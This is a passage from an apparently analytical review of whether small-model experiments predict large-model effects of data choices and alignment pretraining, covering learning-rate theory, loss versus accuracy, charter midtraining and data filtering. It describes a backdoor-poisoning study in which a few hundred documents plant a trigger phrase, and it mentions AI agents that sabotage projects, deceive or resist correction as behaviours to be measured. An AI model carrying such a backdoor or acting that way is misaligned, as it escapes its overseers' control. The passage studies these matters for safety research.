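A single training step suggests why. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), v the gradient of the loss on the test text, and H the matrix that describes how the test loss curves. One step changes the test loss by approximately

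−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first-order term measures how much training on the text moves the model in the direction that lowers its loss on the test text. The second-order term measures how much of that gain is lost because the slope changes as the model moves. Because the second-order term contains η², it hardly matters when the learning rate η is very small but can dominate when η is larger.

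Suppose dataset A has v · g = 1 and gᵀHg = 10, while dataset B has v · g = 0.9 and gᵀHg = 2 (these numbers are invented). At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0089. At η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.08. B lowers the loss more than A once η exceeds 0.025.

Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets and three families of models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the settings of each large model for its own data. They used more than 20,000 training runs in total. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between three kinds of small model and a larger model, GPT2-Large, was below 0.75. With very low rates, it rose above 0.92. It also rose above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model.

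They also proved that a very low learning rate preserves the ranking of datasets in random feature models, if the models are wide enough. Random feature models are much simpler than language models, so the proof supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee that the result holds for language models. Wang and colleagues also point out that Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, even in their large models. The 80% figure may therefore not show how well small models predict the best data when settings are tuned for each dataset.

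A model trained at such a low learning rate learns slowly, so it would presumably be a poor subject for tests of behaviour that require sensible answers. The first-order term also favours training text that resembles the test text. This is useful for finding data that lowers a known loss, but less so for predicting how a model will act in situations unlike its training data.

### Why loss works better than accuracy

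The successful predictions mostly rely on smooth measures, such as loss, and on abilities that small models already have to some degree. They also involve little or no post-training between the small model's test and the large model's.

Smooth measures such as loss help because they can show improvement before a model's answers change. Suppose better data raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 15%, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model still answers incorrectly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.9. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models' losses could predict those of large models even on tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing.

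Magnusson and colleagues also found that small models scored by accuracy on programming problems were little use for choosing data for programming. Scoring them by the probability of the right answer instead raised decision accuracy to about 80%. For five benchmarks, including two of programming, decision accuracy passed 80% with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

This did not work for mathematics. Decision accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance whichever measure was used for the small models. It passed 80% only when the large models were also scored by the probability of the right answer. The small models could therefore predict which data would make correct solutions more probable, but not which data would lead the large model to solve more problems. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) likewise warns that very small models have had too little training to be accurate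 guides when a team wants to improve mathematics and programming along with general ability.

In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) reported that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fluctuated and tended to fall with more training, while larger models steadily improved. To try to predict the larger models' performance better, they had a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each question and measured the small model's loss on that reasoning. Their full method, rBridge, also gives more weight to the tokens that the stronger model was confident about.

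They tested how closely each measure in the 1-billion-parameter model tracked a larger model's accuracy as both models trained on more of the same data. The table shows the average R², which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Measure in the small model | 13-billion-parameter model | The same after fine-tuning | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Loss on the benchmark's answers | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
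| Loss on written-out reasoning | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The same, weighted by confidence | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the written-out reasoning, and the weights add little. Reasoning in ordinary prose looks more like pretraining text than a benchmark's short answer does, so a small model's loss on the reasoning is more informative. Producing the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark.

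However, these figures describe progress on one body of data. Two quantities that both improve with training will correlate to some extent regardless, so a good fit doesn't show that small models can be used to tell good data from bad. Koh and colleagues tested that on Magnusson and colleagues' 25 datasets, using two easier benchmarks. They reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% at 1.2 billion parameters. Other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to do as well. At 7 billion parameters, they had the resources to compare only two datasets. They ranked these correctly on all five benchmarks, but on one they predicted 54% accuracy when the true figure was 45%.

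A team can estimate in advance which tests are worth using. For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of small models' scores across datasets by how much the scores fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of each run. Benchmarks with a higher ratio gave more accurate decisions about larger models (a correlation of 0.79). The calculation needs only the small models, so a safety team could apply it to a test of misaligned choices before starting any large run. The team would still have to choose a measure for each purpose, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found none that was best in every setting.

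### What small models never learn

A smooth measure can't help if the small model learns nothing from the data. König and colleagues point out that researchers can't study an ability in models too small to have it. Small models can fail to learn even simple facts, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace or employer.

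With the share of biographies in the training text fixed, models below a certain size memorized almost none of them, while models somewhat above that size memorized most. The share had a similar threshold. Models with 410 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but 80% of the details when biographies made up 40%. Even after training on each biography about 3,000 times, in a mix that was one-fifth biographies, one 70-million-parameter model had memorized almost none.

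Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training favours whatever lowers the overall loss most. Any one person's birthplace comes up so rarely that a small model gains more by improving on ordinary web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in that text, so it gains more by storing the biographies. The jump appeared in both loss and accuracy, so a team that tested the biographies on small models would have concluded from either measure that they were useless.

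Alignment documents made up only about 1% of the training text in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but they repeat a few principles many times, whereas the biographies contained facts about hundreds of thousands of unrelated people. Models learned more when Gu and colleagues kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each appeared more often. A small model may therefore learn that an AI should accept shutdown but miss a detailed exception that only a few documents mention. The critical share also follows a power law in model size, so a team could estimate it by training models of several sizes.

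Predictions are also less reliable when several things change at once. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. They also cite several reports that scaling laws hold only while the composition of the data stays the same, which is what a safety team wants to change. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a group that trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens and decided against extrapolating scores from smaller runs. The group was changing the architecture, settings and data together, and expected a proper study with small models to cost as much as the run itself. It used two shortened runs, of 1 and 3 trillion tokens, to find faults instead.

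### When post-training comes in between

An accurate prediction about a base model may not hold for the finished assistant, as the experiments on late documents showed. *No Second Run* compared the rankings of 23 checkpoints from its main run before and after the same kind of brief fine-tuning. Among 13 checkpoints from the earlier part of the run, the rank correlation was 0.80, and the checkpoint that had ranked sixth came first after fine-tuning. Among ten later checkpoints, the correlation was 0.44, too low to distinguish from chance with so few. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, the base model's average score hardly changed while the score after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9, so a team that looked only at the base model might have stopped training too soon.

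These checkpoints are hard to rank because they came from one run and were close in quality. The group fine-tuned each only once and used different benchmarks before and after, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance or to the change in benchmarks. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found a similar problem across models from several developers. Base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with the finished models' scores on open-ended medical questions.

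Li and colleagues did better with pairs of written answers, one of which met every requirement while the other broke a few. They measured how often the base model assigned the better answer a higher probability, and this correlated at about 0.9 with the finished models' performance. The method is promising for alignment because a base model that can't yet hold a conversation can still assign probabilities to a good and a bad reply. However, the models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the method can rank data mixes for a single model.

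Outcomes can also be predictable after reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on chess and found that pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), base models that solved more problems when allowed several attempts generally also did better after reinforcement learning.

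In these experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same ability they had measured in the base model. This is often not the case for alignment, because most of a commercial model's reinforcement learning trains other abilities, such as programming.

A safety team should therefore post-train its small models before ranking the data. Fine-tuning and preference training would add little to the cost. Long reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce at small scale, because a model that almost never completes a programming task earns almost no reward. It therefore can't go through the training that would most severely test its values.

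## Whether safety effects found in small models hold in larger ones

Researchers can often use small models to predict which web text will be best for a larger one, as long as they measure something smooth, such as loss. A safety team may instead need to predict whether documents added early will make a large model more honest in situations nobody has written about. Few researchers have tested an alignment method at more than one size. Their results suggest that small models predict some effects well and others not at all.

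### The same experiment at two sizes

Minder and colleagues compared early and late reflections at two model sizes. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, which took 6,300 chip-hours per run. The smaller ones had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which took 790. The table shows the percentage-point lead of the version with reflections throughout pretraining.

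| Test | Lead over late reflections, 1.7 billion | Lead over late reflections, 3 billion | Lead over ordinary model, 1.7 billion | Lead over ordinary model, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar moral dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
| Constitution test, hardest third | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |
| Constitution test, all questions | 9 | About the same | 11 | 12 |

The results for jailbreaks hardly changed with size.

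A team with only the small runs would have correctly concluded that late reflections are enough to protect against jailbreaks and that early ones help a model follow its constitution. But it would have been wrong about the dilemmas. All five small versions, including one trained without the harmful web pages and one given reflections both early and late, chose the risky action between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time. Truthfulness also ranked 13th out of 16 values in all five, but at or near the top in the 3-billion-parameter models with early reflections. The team would have concluded that early reflections teach the constitution's own rules but no wider judgement, and might well have settled for late reflections, which take much less compute to revise.

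The versions with late reflections also lost a little general ability at 3 billion parameters but not at 1.7 billion, so the small runs did not reveal this possible drawback. Minder and colleagues suggest that the loss was either chance or a sign that the model had used some of its capacity for facts to represent the character.

They used only the smaller models to compare different designs for the reflections, such as writing them in the third person or moving them to the end of the document. The standard design had the best overall results, but it barely improved these models' choices in the dilemmas, so the comparisons can't show which design would most improve a larger model's judgement.

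### Why the effect may have grown

The larger models had 1.8 times as many parameters as the smaller ones and five times as much training data. Because reflections made up the same share of the text, the larger models also trained on about five times as many. The growth on the dilemmas could therefore come from model size, training length or the number of reflections.

Separating the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data would be fairly cheap. It would require training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion, each in an ordinary, an early and a late version. If the late versions branch off for the last tenth of training, these runs would take about 11,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 to $33,000 at the prices assumed earlier. One more run, with 500 billion tokens but only a fifth of the reflections, would show whether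 the number of reflections matters.

Chance is another possible explanation, since Minder and colleagues trained each version once at each size. The growth in the early version's lead over the late one is a difference between two differences, so it depends on four runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, its standard error is

√(s² + s² + s² + s²) = 2s

If s is 2 points, as assumed earlier for illustration, growth must exceed about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. The 15-point growth on the dilemmas is well above that threshold, but the 7-point growth on the hardest constitution questions is below it. Nobody has measured s for tests like these, but it would have to be nearly 4 points for the growth on the dilemmas to stop being significant.

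The small models also did very poorly on the constitution test. The ordinary one scored 26%, when guessing would give 25%, and only the early version did better than guessing on the hardest third of the questions. If a model barely understands a question, its answer is weak evidence of its values, so some of the growth on the hard questions may come from better comprehension.

Larger models can have the opposite problem, scoring so high that the test leaves little room to measure improvement. Minder and colleagues gave 240 of the questions to a finished open model with 35 billion parameters, which had never trained on the reflections and did not see the constitution. It answered 94.2% correctly, while the early 3-billion-parameter version scored 66.7% on the full test. Reflections could therefore add at most about 6 points to such a model's score, however much they improved its values. Finding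 out whether they still help at that size would require harder tests.

Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the benefits of early alignment. Their results on the dilemmas support this, but two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI trained a commercial-scale model on the same kind of documents as Tice and colleagues and found smaller effects, though their training process was also different.

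### A model too small to respond

The clearest case of a small-model result that fails to hold in larger models comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Baines and colleagues trained models of several sizes on documents about their trading charter, then fine-tuned them on choices that both followed the charter and had the lowest price. The table shows how often three Gemma 3 models followed the charter when the two conflicted, after 50 million tokens of midtraining.

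| Parameters | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| 12 billion | 65% | 22% | 43 points |
| 27 billion | 62% | 26% | 36 points |

Training on 1 million or 5 million tokens of charter documents also did not change which motive the 4-billion-parameter model followed after fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples. The model could do the task, since it followed the charter at least 94% of the time when all the fine-tuning examples demonstrated it. It had also learned something from the documents, since before any fine-tuning on the task it gave a readable answer 54% of the time after training on them, compared with 6% after training on unrelated text.

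One result suggests that the charter documents had some hidden effect on the 4-billion-parameter model. When 164 of the 8,192 examples clearly favoured the charter, the model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed it in 26% of conflicts, compared with 11% for the model trained on unrelated text. Baines and colleagues describe the model as unaffected by midtraining, and this result is only weak evidence against that because it comes from a single run. But a small model may need a few demonstrations before the documents visibly change its behaviour.

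The effect appeared somewhere between 4 and 12 billion parameters and did not grow between 12 and 27 billion. This pattern resembles the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for memorising biographies more than a steady trend. A team that had tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters would probably have abandoned the method. The effect also grew with the amount of text. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 1 million tokens had no clear effect, 5 million raised charter-following by 10 points, and 50 million raised it by 43.

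The method's main weakness was more consistent across sizes. At 12 billion parameters and above, 164 examples favouring the lowest price removed most or all of the benefit of the charter documents. The reverse test, in which the documents favoured the lowest price and the 164 examples favoured the charter, produced one partial exception. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of conflicts, compared with 9% for the same model trained on unrelated text. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 17% and 11%. Larger models may therefore resist contradictory examples better, but the evidence is one run in one direction of the test.

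### Filtering, poisoning and reversion

Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. At the largest size, this factor was about 30 when they removed whole documents and over 7,000 when they removed individual tokens. Both factors grew with model size, and removing tokens worked better at every size. A team that tested only the smallest models would therefore have chosen the better method but underestimated how well it works in larger ones.

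Loss worked as a measure because it is informative even in very weak models. Rathi and Radford also tested models on medical exam questions, but models below 1.8 billion parameters did so poorly that the scores didn't show whether filtering had helped.

The trend also depends on what researchers measure. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text to restore the missing knowledge, larger models needed less text relative to their pretraining compute. By this measure, filtering became less robust with size. But unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, weakened faster, so filtering's advantage over it grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning.

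Another question is whether a larger model needs more documents to learn a behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase. They added documents in which gibberish followed the trigger, and tested whether models learned to write gibberish after it. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

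Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which helped separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. They used three seeds for each combination and trained 72 models.

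If alignment documents worked the same way, developers would not need more of them for larger runs. The 5.5 billion synthetic tokens that Tice and colleagues used would be about 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, whereas keeping the share at 1% would require 59 billion. Developers would have far less text to rewrite after a policy change, and could use small models to find out how many documents they need.

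Tice and colleagues treat this as an open question, and we have good reason to doubt that values behave like backdoors. Ordinary text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response to it. But ordinary text contains many examples of people lying, and many stories about AI systems that lie. More of this text could dilute the effect of a fixed number of documents about honesty. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened even a backdoor.

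Ji and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning test on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters to find out whether larger models revert more readily to what they learned in pretraining. The larger models' behaviour worsened faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern when they kept model size fixed and increased the pretraining data, using TinyLlama checkpoints taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. Both ranges are narrow, and the researchers leave the exact relationship between model size and the effect to future work.

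This finding suggests that safety taught only in post-training may become more fragile as models grow. The theory that models keep their fit to larger bodies of data better implies mixed results for documents added early. The reflections used to train the larger models of Minder and colleagues came to 2.7 billion tokens, about 35 times as many as the fine-tuning answers but less than a hundredth of the web text. Taken literally, the theory predicts that the model would lose its fit to the reflections 35 times more slowly than to the fine-tuning answers, but more than 100 times faster than to the web text.

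Reversion probably depends on more than the amount of data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and proposes that reversion comes mainly from those that differ most from what the aligned model would predict. Since small and large models make different predictions, the same fine-tuning data could cause different amounts of reversion in them.

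### Measuring misalignment in models that cannot act on it

An AI agent that sabotages a project has to understand the project, use tools and carry out a plan over many steps. Tice and colleagues say their 6.9-billion-parameter models could not do this. They chose to train several weak models instead of fewer models capable of serious misbehaviour, so that they could compare more kinds of data. Their two-option questions therefore measure "propensities rather than execution".

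Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the models would know the format. They then asked each test question in four wordings and with the answers in both orders, because small changes in presentation can affect a model's choice.

Minder and colleagues had a more serious problem with answer order. When asked to reply with A, B, C or D, their models chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever the options were. When allowed to write freely, the models often hedged or refused. The researchers therefore measured the probability the model gave each letter, and presented every question four times so that each option appeared once in each position.

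A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose the log-probability of an option is v, the model's preference for that option, plus b, a bonus that depends only on its position. Adding up the four presentations gives

4v + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄

Every option receives the same four bonuses, so the option with the highest total also has the highest v. This works exactly only if the effects of preference and position add up. Minder and colleagues checked the method on a 35-billion-parameter model, which scored 92.5% by this method and 90.8% when it wrote its answers. The similar scores are reassuring for models that can answer normally, but they are weaker evidence for a model that would have answered A almost every time, because its measured preference may never affect what it writes.

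A test's wording can also affect a model's score as much as training does. After further training on chemistry, the early version no longer tended to answer with a single letter, and the probability it gave to the four letters together fell from 60% to 14% on a sample of questions. It scored 40% on the constitution test with the original wording and about 56% when the researchers started its answer with a phrase such as "The best course of action is option". If they had used only the original wording, this 16-point gap would have looked like a loss of values caused by the chemistry training, when it came from a change in how the model answered questions.

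The labels in a test can be unreliable too. Minder and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 check the 12,130 labels that identify risky actions in the dilemmas. The copies judged 43% clearly correct, 40% borderline and 17% wrong. The researchers kept only the dilemmas with correct labels, but the models ranked in the same order with or without this filtering.

A harder problem is that a model's answers may not predict its actions, as OpenAI's agent tests and the charter experiment showed. Even if a developer used small models to correctly predict how a large model would answer questions about its values, the developer could still be wrong about what the large model would do.

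Researchers who compare models of several sizes tend to choose effects that small models can show. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish because they could detect it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests often can't be measured until after fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford used medicine because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. As a result, the best evidence about scale concerns knowledge and simple habits, and there is much less about honesty or accepting human control.

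### What a sound test would take

A convincing test would train models of several sizes, give them all full post-training, and measure how the largest ones behave. A test of early and late reflections could start from the 3-billion-parameter models of Minder and colleagues and multiply both parameters and tokens by about 3.2 at each step, so that each run takes ten times as much compute as one at the previous size. The table estimates the cost of pretraining an ordinary, an early and a late version at each size, assuming that chips remain equally efficient and that the late version branches off from the ordinary run for the last tenth of training.

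| Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours per run | Seeds | Chip-hours for all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 500 billion | 6,300 | 5 | 66,000 |
| 9.5 billion | 1.6 trillion | 63,000 | 3 | 400,000 |
| 30 billion | 5 trillion | 630,000 | 1 | 1,320,000 |

Writing ten times as many reflections would add about 130,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 1.9 million. At the prices used earlier, that would cost $3 million to $6 million, which is more than most universities can afford but about 2% of the cost of a commercial run of 10²⁶ operations. Long reinforcement learning could double this cost.

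The smaller models would provide an estimate of s, which would help the team judge the single runs at 30 billion parameters. The team should also write down the results it expects from those runs before starting them, because it is easy to find a trend in three points afterwards. The team would need some extra runs at the smallest size to separate the effects of model size, training length and the number of reflections.

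All the models would answer the same questions about values, and those that could work as agents would also do so, with real opportunities to deceive or resist correction. If the 3-billion-parameter models' answers predicted how the 30-billion-parameter models behaved, developers could screen later ideas on small models for about a hundredth of the cost of a large run. Otherwise, they would have to test at least their most promising ideas on models large enough to work as agents.

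The largest models in this test would still use about 110 times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models could rank training data by loss across an even wider compute gap, but nobody has yet shown that small models can predict a larger model's behavior across any gap.
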